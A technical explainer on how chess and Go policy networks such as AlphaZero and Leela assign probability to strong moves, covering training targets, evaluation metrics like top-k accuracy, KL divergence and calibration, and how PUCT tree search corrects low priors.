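# How much probability learned game policies give to strong moves

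## What a game policy is and what its probabilities mean

A game policy is a rule for choosing moves. In current programs for chess, Go and similar board games, the rule is usually a neural network, a mathematical function with millions of adjustable numbers called weights. The network takes a description of the board and assigns a probability to every legal move. Programmers train it by running it on example positions, comparing its output with a target, and adjusting the weights slightly to bring the output closer to the target. The best-known policies belong to three programs. AlphaGo, from the company DeepMind, beat the European Go champion Fan Hui 5–0 in 2015. Its successor, AlphaZero, learned chess, shogi and Go from the rules alone. Leela Chess Zero is an open-source chess program that volunteers modeled on AlphaZero.

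Klein (2022), in *Neural Networks for Chess*, distinguishes searching a position, which means trying out moves and replies, from evaluating it, which means judging it without much calculation. He illustrates the difference with the Greek gift, a sacrifice in which White's bishop takes the pawn on h7 beside the black king. Material is level beforehand, and evaluation alone gives White a small advantage at most. A player has to follow the line (the king takes the bishop, a knight checks from g5) to find that White mates or wins material. A policy has to assign the bishop move a probability without following the line. If that probability is far too low, a program that plays directly from its policy has no other basis for choosing the move, and a program that also searches may search the wrong moves.

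### From a position to scores to probabilities

In *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm*, Silver, Hubert and colleagues (2017) encode the chessboard for AlphaZero's network as a stack of 8×8 grids. One grid marks the pawns of the side to move, another its knights, and so on. The network passes these grids through many layers of arithmetic and outputs 4,672 numbers, one for each conceivable move (64 squares from which to pick up a piece, times 73 ways of moving it). A typical chess position has about 35 legal moves, so nearly all of these numbers are for illegal moves. Silver and colleagues set those to zero and rescale the rest.

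What comes out is at first only a score for each move, and a score can be any number, positive or negative. The softmax function turns scores into probabilities. It raises the constant e (about 2.718) to the power of each score, which makes everything positive, and divides each result by the total, which makes everything add up to 1. With a further number T, the temperature, the formula for the probability of a move *a* with score *z* is

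$$p(a) = \frac{e^{z_a/T}}{\sum_b e^{z_b/T}}$$

where the sum runs over the legal moves. Suppose there are three of them, A, B and C, with scores 2, 1 and 0. At temperature 1 the exponentials are 7.39, 2.72 and 1.00, their total is 11.11, and the probabilities are 66.5%, 24.5% and 9.0%. Halving or doubling the temperature gives the other two columns.

| Move | Score | T = 0.5 | T = 1 | T = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
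| A | 2 | 86.7% | 66.5% | 50.6% |
| B | 1 | 11.7% | 24.5% | 30.7% |
| C | 0 | 1.6% | 9.0% | 18.6% |

The moves are in the same order in every column because temperature cannot change their ranking. It can change their probabilities a great deal. Move C gets 1.6% or 18.6% from the same network, depending on the temperature. As T approaches zero, the top move's probability approaches 100%. At any positive temperature, every legal move has a nonzero probability, though it can be too small to matter in practice.

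### The value estimate and the tree search

AlphaZero's network also outputs a value estimate, a single number between −1 and 1 that predicts the result of the game from the current position, where 1 is a win, 0 is a draw and −1 is a loss. An estimate of 0.2 could mean 20% wins and 80% draws, or 60% wins and 40% losses. Newer Leela networks give separate probabilities for win, draw and loss, which removes that ambiguity.

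The prediction always assumes a particular kind of play. Silver, Huang and colleagues (2016), who introduced AlphaGo in *Mastering the Game of Go with Deep Neural Networks and Tree Search*, wanted to know the result under perfect play. They could not compute it, so they trained their value network on games that their strongest policy played against itself.

Monte Carlo tree search combines the network's policy and value outputs. It runs many simulations from the current position, each following one path down a tree of possible continuations. At each step, it selects a move that combines a high policy probability, a good average value so far and few earlier visits. When a simulation reaches a position not yet in the tree, the network evaluates it, and the search includes that value in the average for every move on the path. After a fixed number of simulations (800 per move during AlphaZero's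 training), each move from the current position has a visit count, which is the number of times the search tried it. In a match, the program plays the move with the highest visit count.

The policy's probability for a move before any of this happens is the move's prior. *Assessing Game Balance with AlphaZero* (2020) describes priors as weights given at a "first glance" of the board, and the later simulations can overturn them. The gain from doing so is large. Ruoss, Delétang and colleagues (2024), in *Amortized Planning with Large-Scale Transformers*, ran a chess tournament in which AlphaZero's policy alone had a rating of 1777 and the same program with 400 simulations per move had 2470. (These are Elo ratings, a scale on which a lead of 230 points corresponds to winning about 79% of the time.)

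### What 5% means depends on the training target

Two policies can both give a move 5% and mean quite different things by it, because they learned to match different targets.

The human-trained AlphaGo policy learned from 30 million positions on the KGS Go server. For each position, training raised the logarithm of the probability of the move that the human had played. This favors probabilities that match how often players choose each move. Say that 70% of players choose A in a certain kind of position, 25% choose B and 5% choose C. A network that assigns 70%, 25% and 5% gets an average penalty (minus the logarithm) of 0.746, while one that assigns 90%, 9% and 1% gets 0.906. So a 5% probability is the network's estimate that about one in twenty players from that server would choose the move. It doesn't measure the move's strength, and a popular mistake should get a higher probability than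 a brilliant move that few people see.

AlphaZero and Leela learn from visit counts instead. After each search during self-play (games of the program against itself), the policy's target for each move is that move's share of the visits, so 5% is a forecast that about 40 of the search's 800 simulations would go to the move. The target also depends on the convention for converting visits to shares. *The Surprising Effectiveness of Approximate Value Iteration in Self-Play* (2026) gives the general formula, which first raises each visit count to the power 1/τ, where τ is another temperature. If three moves receive 600, 160 and 40 visits, the third move's target is 5% with τ = 1 but 0.4% with τ = 0.5.

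The number of visits a search gives a move is also only loosely related to the move's strength. During training, AlphaZero adds random noise to the priors at the start of each search, so some visits are due only to the noise. Miłosz, Duch and Grabowski (2026) point out in *Beyond Search-Imitation* that the search keeps returning to every move with an appreciable prior until its count catches up, which spreads out the visits wherever more than one move is reasonable. They call the visit distribution a "noisy proxy" for the move that would do best without search. This seems fair, since a policy that reproduces the visit counts perfectly has learned to predict how a search distributes its visits, rather than which move is strongest.

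A third kind of target comes from a conventional engine. Ruoss and colleagues used Stockfish, a leading open-source chess program, to annotate positions from 10 million human games. In one version of their experiment, the target was the move that Stockfish rated highest after spending 50 milliseconds on each legal move. A 5% probability from that network means an estimated 5% chance that Stockfish would pick the move. Each position has a single recorded answer, so the 5% mostly reflects the network's uncertainty about that answer rather than the variation found among human players.

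Their main version instead predicts the win percentage Stockfish would give each move separately, so a distribution over moves has to be built from those values. Suppose three moves have predicted win chances of 0.60, 0.58 and 0.20. A softmax at temperature 0.1 gives them probabilities of 54%, 45% and 1%. At temperature 0.005, the first move gets 98% and the second, which is almost as good, gets 2%. A small probability from such a policy may therefore reflect the chosen temperature more than the strength of the move.

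The last target is the result of the game. Silver and colleagues made a second AlphaGo policy by starting from the human-trained weights and having the network play earlier versions of itself. After each game, training raised the probability of the winner's moves and lowered the probability of the loser's. This target gives the probabilities no frequency to match. Miłosz and colleagues explain that such updates keep raising the probability of whatever currently looks best and reinforce only moves that the policy samples, so a move whose probability has fallen nearly to zero is unlikely to recover. A 5% probability is what remains after these updates, and it depends on how long training has run and on any term the programmers added to keep the probabilities spread out.

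That narrowing may make a policy less useful for guiding search. AlphaGo's reward-trained policy won more than 80% of its games against the human-trained one, but the human-trained policy guided the search better. Silver and colleagues write that this is "presumably" because humans select "a diverse beam of promising moves", whereas reward training aims at a single best move. They report no experiment that isolates this effect.

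A policy probability of 5% does not mean that the move has a 5% chance of winning under any of these targets. If a position offers two checkmates, each wins with certainty, but a policy that divides its probability evenly between them gives each 50%. In a hopeless position, the probabilities of the moves still add up to 100%.

*Impartial Games* (Zhou and Riis, 2022) describes a chess position in which White can force mate in two moves, starting with a queen sacrifice on g8. Leela's policy gave the sacrifice a probability of 15.96% and a knight move to f7 a probability of 60.69%. The same network's value estimates favored the sacrifice, putting White's winning chances at 79.4% after it and 36.2% after the knight move. After 11 nodes (positions examined), the search had switched from the knight move to the sacrifice.

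### Top-move play and sampled play

A policy can play without search in two simple ways. Top-move play always takes the move with the highest probability. Sampled play draws a move at random according to the probabilities, so it chooses a 5% move about one time in twenty. Top-move play never chooses a strong move that ranks below another move, whether its probability is 45% or 0.1%. Sampled play will sometimes choose such a move, but it can also choose any bad move.

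That second effect can greatly reduce playing strength. *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior* (Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek, 2025) rated the same Leela policy at 2268 when it played its top move and at 1367 when it sampled moves at temperature 1. The paper lists an outside reference player only for the top-move games, so the exact gap is uncertain, but that is unlikely to account for a difference of 900 points.

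People who build these programs mix the two methods. Ruoss and colleagues generally used top-move play, but on the public chess site Lichess they sampled the first five moves at a very low temperature, 0.005, so that opponents could not keep winning by repeating one game. AlphaZero sampled from the visit counts during training, for variety, and took the most-visited move in matches. Taking the most-visited move is top-move play applied to the search's output, which is easy to confuse with top-move play from the prior. *Engineering Efficient Self-Play Chess* (2026) therefore separates test games played by the policy alone, which test the immediate choice of move, from games with search, which test how useful the policy and the value estimate are together.

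### What counts as a strong move

A strong move keeps the best result still achievable, whether that is a win or a draw. In a lost position every move qualifies, so tests of policies usually leave such positions out or use a finer measure. The definition assumes perfect play from both sides afterwards, which nobody can compute for whole games of chess or Go. In the AlphaGo paper, Silver and colleagues put chess at about 35 legal moves per position and 80 moves per game, which gives roughly 10 to the power 123 sequences, and Go at about 250 and 150, which gives roughly 10 to the power 359. In practice, then, people judge whether a move is strong by some reference, and some references are more authoritative than others.

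Exact solutions are the most reliable way to identify strong moves. An endgame tablebase is a database, computed backwards from final positions, that gives the optimal move in every chess position with up to six pieces and in some with seven. In a few games, a formula finds the winning moves. In Nim, players take turns removing counters from one heap, and whoever takes the last counter wins. A short calculation with the heap sizes in binary finds every winning move. With heaps of 1, 2 and 4, only one of the seven legal moves wins, which is to reduce the heap of 4 to 3.

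Outside such positions, the usual reference is a deep search by a strong engine, which is very good but can be wrong. Ruoss and colleagues labelled their training data with a Stockfish setting that scored 2711 in their tournament. The same engine scored 2935 with 1.5 seconds for the whole position, so the training labels cannot all have been the best available.

Puzzles are a third reference. Each puzzle that Sandmann and colleagues took from Lichess has one clear winning line, and all the alternatives are significantly worse. The alternatives do not necessarily lose, however, so a "wrong" answer sometimes still wins the game.

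Many positions have several strong moves, and then a divided policy need not be in error. Four equally good moves with 25% each leave nothing on bad moves, although the top probability looks timid and a test that accepts one answer would mark three of the four as failures. A 5% move is harmless if the other 95% lies on moves that are just as good, and alarming if it is the only move that saves the game. (In games with hidden information a player may even need to divide the probability on purpose, in order to stay unpredictable.)

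Such ties caused a problem for Ruoss and colleagues. They had mapped every forced mate to a win percentage of 100%, so their network couldn't distinguish a mate in three from a mate in five. In one game it skipped the knight check that mates in three and played another that mates in five. Both moves keep the win, so both are strong by the definition above. But the network has no memory of its earlier choices and can switch from one winning plan to another, and Ruoss and colleagues report that it sometimes failed to finish games it had nearly won.

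### The bishop move to d5

Zhou and Riis compared AlphaZero and Leela on a single chess position for which a 2019 book by Matthew Sadler and Natasha Regan had published AlphaZero's evaluations. White is to move, and the best move, according to Zhou and Riis, is bishop to d5. Their figures for the four leading candidates on AlphaZero's list, which the table names by destination square, are these:

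| Move to | AlphaZero prior | Leela prior | AlphaZero win chance, 64 nodes | Leela win chance, 64 nodes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| d3 | 29.77% | 6.01% | 60.1% | 62.8% |
| f3 | 18.82% | 12.36% | 64.5% | 62.8% |
| c6 | 16.15% | 16.27% | 77.3% | 71.2% |
| d5 | 10.21% | 23.13% | 87.1% | 71.6% |

The bishop move ranks fourth in AlphaZero's prior and first in Leela's. Both policies learned from visit counts, so AlphaZero's 10.21% for the bishop move predicts about 82 visits in a search of 800 simulations. Playing the top move from AlphaZero's policy would have meant playing d3, while sampling from it would have picked the bishop move about one time in ten. After 64 nodes of search, the bishop move had the highest estimated winning chance in both programs, though Leela's estimate was only 0.4 percentage points higher than for the move to c6. At 256 nodes, Leela's margin had grown to 4.5 points.

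How bad AlphaZero's prior was here depends on the reference used to judge the moves. The verdict on d5 rests on search, not an exact solution, and the two searches come from the same family of programs, so their agreement is weaker evidence than agreement between unrelated programs would be. There may also be other strong moves besides d5. If White also wins after the move to c6, which Leela's numbers at 64 nodes hardly rule out, then AlphaZero's prior gave strong moves 26%, not 10%.

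## How to measure the probability given to strong moves

AlphaZero's 10.21% for the bishop move to d5 describes a single position. To judge a policy, researchers have to combine such probabilities over thousands of positions, and how good the policy looks depends largely on how they combine them. The most common measure is the share of positions in which the policy's most probable move is right. That is a fair summary if the policy always plays its most probable move, but it doesn't measure how much probability the strong move gets in positions where the most probable move is wrong.

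The differences between the measures are easier to see in an invented position with five legal moves. B and C win, A and D draw, and E loses, so B and C are the strong moves. The table gives each move's expected score according to a strong engine (the probability of a win plus half the probability of a draw), its share of the visits in a tree search guided by a separate network, and its probability under two policies, one broad and one narrow.

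| Move | Result | Expected score | Visit share | Broad policy | Narrow policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | draw | 52% | 10% | 40% | 95% |
| B | win | 98% | 60% | 35% | 1% |
| C | win | 95% | 25% | 15% | 0.6% |
| D | draw | 49% | 4% | 7% | 3% |
| E | loss | 4% | 1% | 3% | 0.4% |

### Measures of rank

Top-1 accuracy is the share of positions in which the policy's top move is strong. If *W(s)* is the set of strong moves in position *s*, and the bold 1 stands for 1 when the statement in brackets is true and 0 otherwise, then over *n* positions

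$$\text{top-1} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\mathbf{1}\left[\arg\max_a p(a \mid s_i) \in W(s_i)\right]$$

Ruoss and colleagues call this action accuracy and use a stricter version that counts only Stockfish's highest-rated move as correct. Both invented policies put A first, so both score 0. If they always played their top move, both would give up the win. If they sampled their moves instead, the broad policy would find a winning move half the time, and the narrow one about once in 60 tries.

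Top-*k* accuracy relaxes the test and asks whether any strong move is among the policy's first *k*:

$$\text{top-}k = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\mathbf{1}\left[\min_{a \in W(s_i)} \text{rank}(a \mid s_i) \le k\right]$$

The broad policy ranks B second and passes at *k* = 2, while the narrow policy ranks it third and doesn't pass until *k* = 3. Reporting the whole rank distribution (how often the best-placed strong move comes first, second, third and so on) gives the pass rate for every *k*.

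Ranks only crudely distinguish a policy that narrowly prefers the wrong move from one that gives the right move very little probability. At *k* = 3, the two policies tie again, although the broad one gives B 35% and the narrow one gives it 1%. Every policy also gets perfect top-3 accuracy in positions with three or fewer legal moves. A near miss therefore requires that the top move is wrong and that a strong move ranks just below it with substantial probability, which is true of the broad policy but not the narrow one.

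Kendall's tau compares the whole ranking with a reference ranking. It goes through every pair of moves and checks whether the two rankings put them in the same order. With *m* legal moves,

$$\tau = \frac{\text{pairs in the same order} - \text{pairs in opposite order}}{m(m-1)/2}$$

so 1 means identical rankings, −1 means exactly reversed, and 0 means no relation. The engine's order here is B, C, A, D, E. The broad policy has two of the ten pairs the wrong way round (A above B and A above C), which gives (8 − 2)/10 = 0.6. The narrow policy also puts D above both winning moves, so it gets (6 − 4)/10 = 0.2. Ruoss and colleagues average this number over their test positions, with Stockfish's evaluation of every legal move as the reference.

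Tau has a serious weakness as a measure of how a policy treats strong moves, because it counts all pairs of moves equally. A high tau mostly shows that the policy can order ordinary and bad moves. A position with 35 legal moves has 595 pairs, and only 34 of them involve the best move. A policy that ranked the best move last and everything else perfectly would still get a tau of 0.89.

### Measures of probability

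The average log-probability of the strong move uses the number that ranks discard. If each position has one marked answer *a\**,

$$L = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\ln p(a_i^* \mid s_i)$$

With B as the marked move, the broad policy scores ln 0.35 = −1.05 and the narrow one scores ln 0.01 = −4.61. Halving the probability always lowers the score by 0.69, whether it falls from 80% to 40% or from 0.8% to 0.4%. The measure can therefore separate cases that top-1 accuracy counts as the same. However, C also wins, and the formula ignores the probability given to it, so a policy that put everything on C would get a terrible score despite playing the position perfectly.

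Adding up the probability of all the strong moves solves that problem:

$$M(s) = \sum_{a \in W(s)} p(a \mid s)$$

*M* is the most direct measure of coverage, and it equals the chance that a move sampled from the policy is strong. It is 50% for the broad policy and 1.6% for the narrow one. It doesn't show whether the policy's top move is strong, since *M* can be 50% either way. It also depends on how many of the legal moves are strong. If 30 of 35 legal moves hold a draw, choosing uniformly at random gives 86%. An average of *M* over ordinary game positions can be high for this reason alone, so it should be reported with the figure for random choice or limited to positions with few strong moves.

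Entropy measures how spread out the probabilities are, without any reference at all:

$$H(p) = -\sum_a p(a)\ln p(a)$$

Entropy is 0 when one move has all the probability and reaches its maximum, the logarithm of the number of legal moves, when all moves are equally likely. The unit is the nat, which means that the logarithms are natural. The broad policy has an entropy of 1.31 nats out of a possible 1.61, and the narrow policy has 0.25. Raising *e* to these powers gives the number of equally likely moves that would have the same entropy, which is 3.7 for the broad policy and 1.3 for the narrow one.

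Entropy doesn't show whether a policy favors the right moves, so low entropy can be good or bad. Swapping the narrow policy's probabilities for A and B, so that B gets 95%, leaves its entropy at 0.25. Sandmann and colleagues read move probabilities from successive layers of Leela's network and found that the typical entropy barely changed from layer to layer, while the ranking of the moves changed almost completely.

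### KL divergence in both directions

When the reference is itself a distribution, such as the visit shares of a search, KL divergence measures how far the policy lies from it. There are two versions. With the reference *r* first,

$$D_{KL}(r \parallel p) = \sum_a r(a)\ln\frac{r(a)}{p(a)}$$

and with the policy first,

$$D_{KL}(p \parallel r) = \sum_a p(a)\ln\frac{p(a)}{r(a)}$$

Both KL divergences are 0 when the policy and the reference distribution agree and positive otherwise. Miłosz and colleagues call the one with the reference first the forward KL and the other the reverse KL. Each weights moves by their probability under the distribution that comes first, so the forward KL depends mostly on moves that are likely under the reference, and the reverse KL depends mostly on moves that are likely under the policy.

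A third policy might put nearly all its probability on B. Its reverse KL would be at most ln(1/0.60) = 0.51, because the search also favors B and the policy's near-zero probability on C carries almost no weight. Its forward KL could be arbitrarily large, because C has 25% of the visits and the term 0.25 × ln(0.25/*p*(C)) grows without limit as *p*(C) approaches zero. The forward KL therefore penalizes dropping a move to which the reference gives substantial probability, while the reverse KL penalizes putting probability on moves that the reference has all but ruled out, which has little effect on the forward KL.

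The forward KL is usually the more informative direction for measuring the probability given to strong moves, provided the reference puts its weight on those moves. It is also the part of Leela's policy loss that the network can change. That loss is the cross-entropy between the visit shares and the policy, which, as Miłosz and colleagues point out, equals the forward KL plus the entropy of the visit shares. Training therefore heavily penalizes Leela's policy for giving almost no probability to a move that the search visited often.

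Entropy turns out to be a reverse KL in disguise. It equals the logarithm of the number of legal moves minus the reverse KL to a uniform distribution, which for the broad policy is 1.61 − 0.30. (Sandmann and colleagues also use the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which compares each of two distributions with their average. It gives the same answer in either order and never exceeds ln 2, so it can't explode when a move approaches zero.)

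Here are the results for the two policies, including the gap between visit share and prior, which comes up below.

| Measure | Broad policy | Narrow policy |
|---|---|---|
| Top-1 accuracy | 0 | 0 |
| Top-2 accuracy | 1 | 0 |
| Top-3 accuracy | 1 | 1 |
| Kendall's tau | 0.6 | 0.2 |
| Log-probability of B | −1.05 | −4.61 |
| Total on strong moves | 50% | 1.6% |
| Entropy (nats) | 1.31 | 0.25 |
| KL, visit shares first | 0.28 | 3.18 |
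| KL, policy first | 0.36 | 2.06 |
| Visit share minus prior, for B | 25 points | 59 points |

### Calibration

A policy is calibrated if its probabilities match frequencies: among all the moves to which it gives about 5%, about 5% turn out to be the right answer. In symbols, for every probability *q*,

$$\Pr\left(a \text{ is the answer} \mid p(a \mid s) = q\right) = q$$

One position can't show this, so calibration has no row in the table. The usual test collects the moves from many positions, sorts them into bins by probability, and compares each bin's average probability with the share of its moves that were right. The expected calibration error averages the differences, weighting each bin by its size:

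$$\text{ECE} = \sum_b \frac{n_b}{n}\left|f_b - \bar{p}_b\right|$$

where bin *b* contains *n_b* of the *n* moves, a share *f_b* of them were right, and their average probability was *p̄_b*. Suppose 10,000 moves received between 4% and 6%, averaging 5%. If 500 of them were right, the policy is calibrated in this range. If 1,200 were right, its small probabilities are systematically too small, and a 5% move deserves more attention than the number suggests.

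A calibration test has to compare the policy's probabilities with its training target, whether that is the human's move, Stockfish's choice or the average visit share. Counting every strong move as correct doesn't work when a position has several. If a policy gives four winning moves 25% each, all of its 25% moves are strong, so it would look badly underconfident.

A policy can also be well calibrated without giving strong moves the probability they should have. In positions with 35 legal moves and one correct move, a policy that gives every move 1/35 is perfectly calibrated but doesn't help identify the correct one. A more serious problem is that errors can cancel within a bin. If sacrifices make up 7% of the moves in the 5% bin and are correct 30% of the time, while the other moves are correct 3% of the time, about 5% of all moves in the bin are correct. The policy then looks well calibrated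 even though it gives sacrifices a sixth of the probability they should have.

### From one move to a whole line

Many wins require several strong moves in a row. Solution probability is the chance that sampled play finds all of them. If the winning line passes through *M* positions in which the solver has to find a move, it is

$$P = \prod_{t=1}^{M}\;\sum_{a \in W(s_t)} p(a \mid s_t)$$

A policy that gives the winning move 90% in each of five positions completes the line 59% of the time. If one of the five drops to 1%, the probability of completing the line can't exceed 1%, however good the other four are. When a position has two winning moves, the formula of Miłosz and colleagues counts both. It then continues along the recorded line, even though the other winning move would lead to a different position, so the result is an approximation.

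Solution probability and top-move play can give very different results. Suppose a line has three moves to find, and the policy ranks each one first with a probability of 45%. Top-move play solves the line every time, while sampled play solves it about 9% of the time. If a correct move narrowly ranks second, top-move play never solves the line, but sampled play sometimes does. Which measure matters depends on how the program will choose its moves.

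To summarize many puzzles, one has to average, and the choice of average makes a surprising difference. Miłosz and colleagues give an example with three puzzles whose solution probabilities are 0.9, 0.899 and 0.001. The ordinary, arithmetic mean is 0.600. The geometric mean, which multiplies the three and takes the cube root, is 0.093. In general it is

$$\exp\left(\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\ln P_i\right)$$

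The arithmetic mean hides the low probability on the third puzzle because two good results can outweigh any bad one. If that probability fell from 0.001 to 0.0001, the arithmetic mean would still round to 0.600, while the geometric mean would fall to 0.043. Miłosz and colleagues report the geometric mean by default, and they treat a large gap between the two means as a warning that a policy has come to give some solutions very high probability and others almost none. For one retrained policy, the arithmetic mean on hard puzzles was 0.60 and the geometric mean was 0.01.

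The geometric mean has the opposite fault of being very sensitive to bad data. Suppose a policy gives 0.9 to every correct solution, but 1% of the puzzles have a wrong answer on record, to which it rightly gives 0.0001. These wrong answers lower the geometric mean by about 9%. It is therefore better to report both means than to rely on one, and better still to report the whole distribution of *P*.

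Miłosz and colleagues also define trajectory coverage, which despite its name has nothing to do with strong moves. It measures how many different lines a policy is really willing to play. Starting from some position, they let the policy sample a continuation of *N* moves for both sides, record its probability, remove that line from the possibilities, rescale the rest and draw again. After *K* draws, the trajectory coverage is the expected total probability of the lines drawn so far:

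$$\Omega_K^N(s) = \mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{i=1}^{K} p(\xi_i \mid s)\right]$$

Here each ξ is one line, and its probability is the product of its moves' original probabilities. The useful number is how many lines must be drawn before their probabilities add up to a stated share, such as 95%. A toy game with two moves in each position and lines of two moves has four possible lines. If a policy always splits 50–50, each line has a probability of 25%, and it takes all four to reach 95%. If it always splits 99–1, one line has a probability of about 98%. That line will almost always be drawn first, so one line is usually enough.

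From chess's starting position there are 197,281 legal continuations of four moves, two by each side. The Leela network that Miłosz and colleagues started from needed about 22,000 draws to reach 95%. That is broad, but a policy could be equally broad over bad lines. Trajectory coverage is the multi-move counterpart of entropy, and neither measures the quality of the lines, so coverage is best at showing that a policy has collapsed onto very few of them. Solution probability is also needed to show whether the lost lines were worth keeping.

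### The gap between the prior and the search

Where no exact solution exists, a program's own search offers a cheap check on its policy. Feng, Veeriah and colleagues (2025), in *Generating Creative Chess Puzzles*, wanted to generate chess puzzles whose solutions look wrong at first glance, and so needed a number for counter-intuitiveness. One of their candidates takes the move *a\** that AlphaZero's search visits most and subtracts its prior from its share of visits:

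$$\text{gap} = \frac{N(a^*)}{\sum_b N(b)} - p(a^*)$$

where *N* is a move's visit count. In the invented position, B has 60% of the visits, so the gap is 25 points for the broad policy and 59 for the narrow one. A companion measure starts from the prior's favorite move and checks how its share changes. Move A falls from 40% to 10% in one case and from 95% to 10% in the other. Feng and colleagues also tried a penalty for high-entropy priors, presumably because a low probability is less surprising when the policy spreads itself thin everywhere.

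The gap did poorly at detecting puzzles that humans find counter-intuitive. Feng and colleagues tuned combinations of measures on 84 hand-picked positions and tested them on 41 others, scoring each combination by average precision, which is high if the counter-intuitive positions rank at the top. A combination that gave the gap a small weight scored 0.55 on the test positions, about what a random order would score with this mix of examples. Adding measures of how Stockfish's assessment changes during its search raised the score to 0.74. The version they adopted dropped the gap and relied mainly on the depth at which Stockfish first finds the solution.

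But I wouldn't count this heavily against using the gap to test a policy, because the target there was human taste and the sample was tiny.

Sandmann and colleagues got a much clearer signal when they reran Leela's training search on puzzles that its policy gets wrong. On average, the search put 93.1% of its visits on the correct move. The policy didn't rank that move first, so its prior was below 50%, and the average gap between visit share and prior must have been more than 43 points.

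The gap between prior and search can be close to zero even when the policy underrates a strong move. The prior guides the search, so a move with a very low prior may get no visits, and the search then repeats the prior's error. A small gap is evidence that the policy is accurate only if the search was large enough to correct such errors, or if an unrelated engine confirms the result.

### Choices that change the answer

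All of these measures except entropy and trajectory coverage need a reference, and a weak reference can make a policy's mistakes count as correct. Miłosz and colleagues show a puzzle in which a knight sacrifice wins. Leela's value estimate gave the solver an expected score of 3% after the sacrifice and 6–7% after the alternatives, while 1.5 seconds of Stockfish gave 100% and 0%. A policy that avoids the sacrifice would therefore be scored as correct if Leela's value estimate were the reference.

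The reference also determines which positions have a single answer. Feng and colleagues accept a position as a puzzle if the best move leads the second-best by at least 0.5 on their scale of winning chances, whereas Lichess requires 0.7. About 5% of Lichess's published puzzles failed their check, even though their threshold is looser. They mention other small differences between the two procedures.

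Studies also differ in which alternative solutions they accept. Ruoss and colleagues count a puzzle as solved only if the policy reproduces the entire recorded line. Sandmann and colleagues also accept any line that ends in checkmate, and Miłosz and colleagues accept any optimal mating move when a position has several. Scores under different rules therefore aren't directly comparable, and neither are scores per move and per puzzle. On 100,000 puzzles, the starting network of Miłosz and colleagues chose a wrong move in 3% of the positions but failed 6% of the puzzles, because one wrong move fails the whole puzzle.

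The choice of positions probably affects the measured probability most. Only 4.3% of the positions that Feng and colleagues took from ordinary Lichess games had a unique solution by their test, against 95% of the Lichess puzzles. A puzzle set therefore tests a policy on a kind of position that is rare in ordinary games, and a sample of ordinary games includes too few of these positions to show much about how the policy handles them. Difficulty also has a large effect. The network that solved 94% of the general puzzles solved 60% of puzzles rated 2400 or higher.

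Changing the temperature does not affect top-*k* accuracy, rank or Kendall's tau, but it changes nearly every other measure. Doubling the temperature of the narrow policy raises the total probability it gives to moves B and C from 1.6% to 12.8%. Miłosz and colleagues give a real example from an endgame where one of the 24 legal moves is checkmate. At temperature 1, their starting network gave the checkmate 68.7% and a harmless check 26.6%. At 0.008, the temperature they used there in self-play, the checkmate got practically 100%.

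Published figures don't always use the same temperature, even within one paper. Miłosz and colleagues compute solution probability at temperature 1, but trajectory coverage at the temperature used in self-play. Leela's search can apply a temperature to the policy's scores before using them as priors, while Sandmann and colleagues analyze the plain softmax. A probability from such an analysis may therefore differ from the prior the search uses.

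Finally, small differences need large samples. For an accuracy *q* measured on *n* independent puzzles, the 95% interval is roughly

$$q \pm 1.96\sqrt{\frac{q(1-q)}{n}}$$

Near 94% accuracy, Miłosz and colleagues estimate the sampling error at about ±0.45 percentage points for 10,000 puzzles and ±0.15 for 100,000. They built the larger set because their retrained policies differed by only a few tenths of a point. At 60% accuracy on 20,000 hard puzzles, the error is ±0.68 points. Comparing two policies puzzle by puzzle on the same set is usually more precise than comparing their separate averages, because both policies face the same easy and hard puzzles. These error ranges don't include random variation between training runs, and Miłosz and colleagues trained each version only once.

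Rare failures are even harder to measure. If a policy gives the only strong move less than 1% probability in one of every 500 positions, a set of 10,000 positions will contain about 20 such cases, give or take 9. If a set of that size contains none, the true rate could still be as high as 3 in 10,000.

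## What a low probability costs in search and in learning

Search and further training can both correct a policy that ranks a strong move too low, but the lower the move's probability, the longer the correction takes. A search may need anywhere from a dozen to several hundred thousand extra simulations.

### The rule that guides the search

At every step of a simulation, AlphaZero's search follows the move with the highest score. The formula for the score, known as PUCT (short for predictor, upper confidence bound and trees), is

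$$\text{score}(a) = Q(a) + c\,P(a)\,\frac{\sqrt{N}}{1+n(a)}$$

*Q(a)* is the average value, on a scale from −1 to 1, of the simulations that have gone through the move. *P(a)* is the prior, *n(a)* is the number of visits to the move, and *N* is the total number of visits to all moves in the position. The constant *c* sets the weight of the prior relative to the values. The term after the plus sign is a bonus that is largest for moves with a high prior and few visits. A move's bonus rises slowly as the search visits other moves and drops when the search visits that move. Grill and colleagues (2020), in *Monte-Carlo tree search as regularized policy optimization*, describe the rule as handcrafted and only partly understood.

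In a simplified example, a position has two legal moves. A is ordinary and has a prior of 90%, while B is strong and has a prior of 10%. The network values the position after A at 0.2 and the position after B at 0.8, and every later visit returns the same value. The constant *c* is 1.5. Untried moves start with an average value of 0, as in the version that *Accelerating Monte-Carlo Tree Search with Optimized Posterior Policies* (Frankston and Howard, 2026) describes.

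The first simulation only evaluates the starting position and collects the priors. *N* is then 0, so both moves score 0. If the program breaks the tie by taking A, the network evaluates the new position and the program records one visit with a value of 0.2. The next simulation returns to the starting position, where A now scores 0.2 + 1.5 × 0.9 × 1/2 = 0.875 and B scores 1.5 × 0.1 × 1 = 0.15, so the search takes A again. In a real game, this second visit to A would go one move deeper and apply the same formula to the opponent's replies, with the signs of the values reversed. The table shows some of the later choices.

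| Visits to A | Visits to B | Score of A | Score of B | Next visit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0.875 | 0.150 | A |
| 4 | 0 | 0.740 | 0.300 | A |
| 9 | 0 | 0.605 | 0.450 | A |
| 13 | 0 | 0.548 | 0.541 | A |
| 14 | 0 | 0.537 | 0.561 | B |
| 14 | 1 | 0.549 | 1.090 | B |
| 14 | 34 | 0.824 | 0.830 | B |
| 14 | 35 | 0.830 | 0.829 | A |

The fifteenth visit goes to B, the network gives B a high value, and the next 34 visits go there too. But the program plays the most-visited move, and B doesn't take the lead until the 29th visit. When one move has taken nearly all the earlier visits, the search therefore needs about twice as many total visits to play a better move as to discover it.

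According to Leela Chess Zero's *Engine parameters*, the program stops searching moves that can no longer become the best in the time remaining, and by default it drops them slightly before that point. A move whose first visit was due late in the search may therefore never be visited.

### How long an untried move waits

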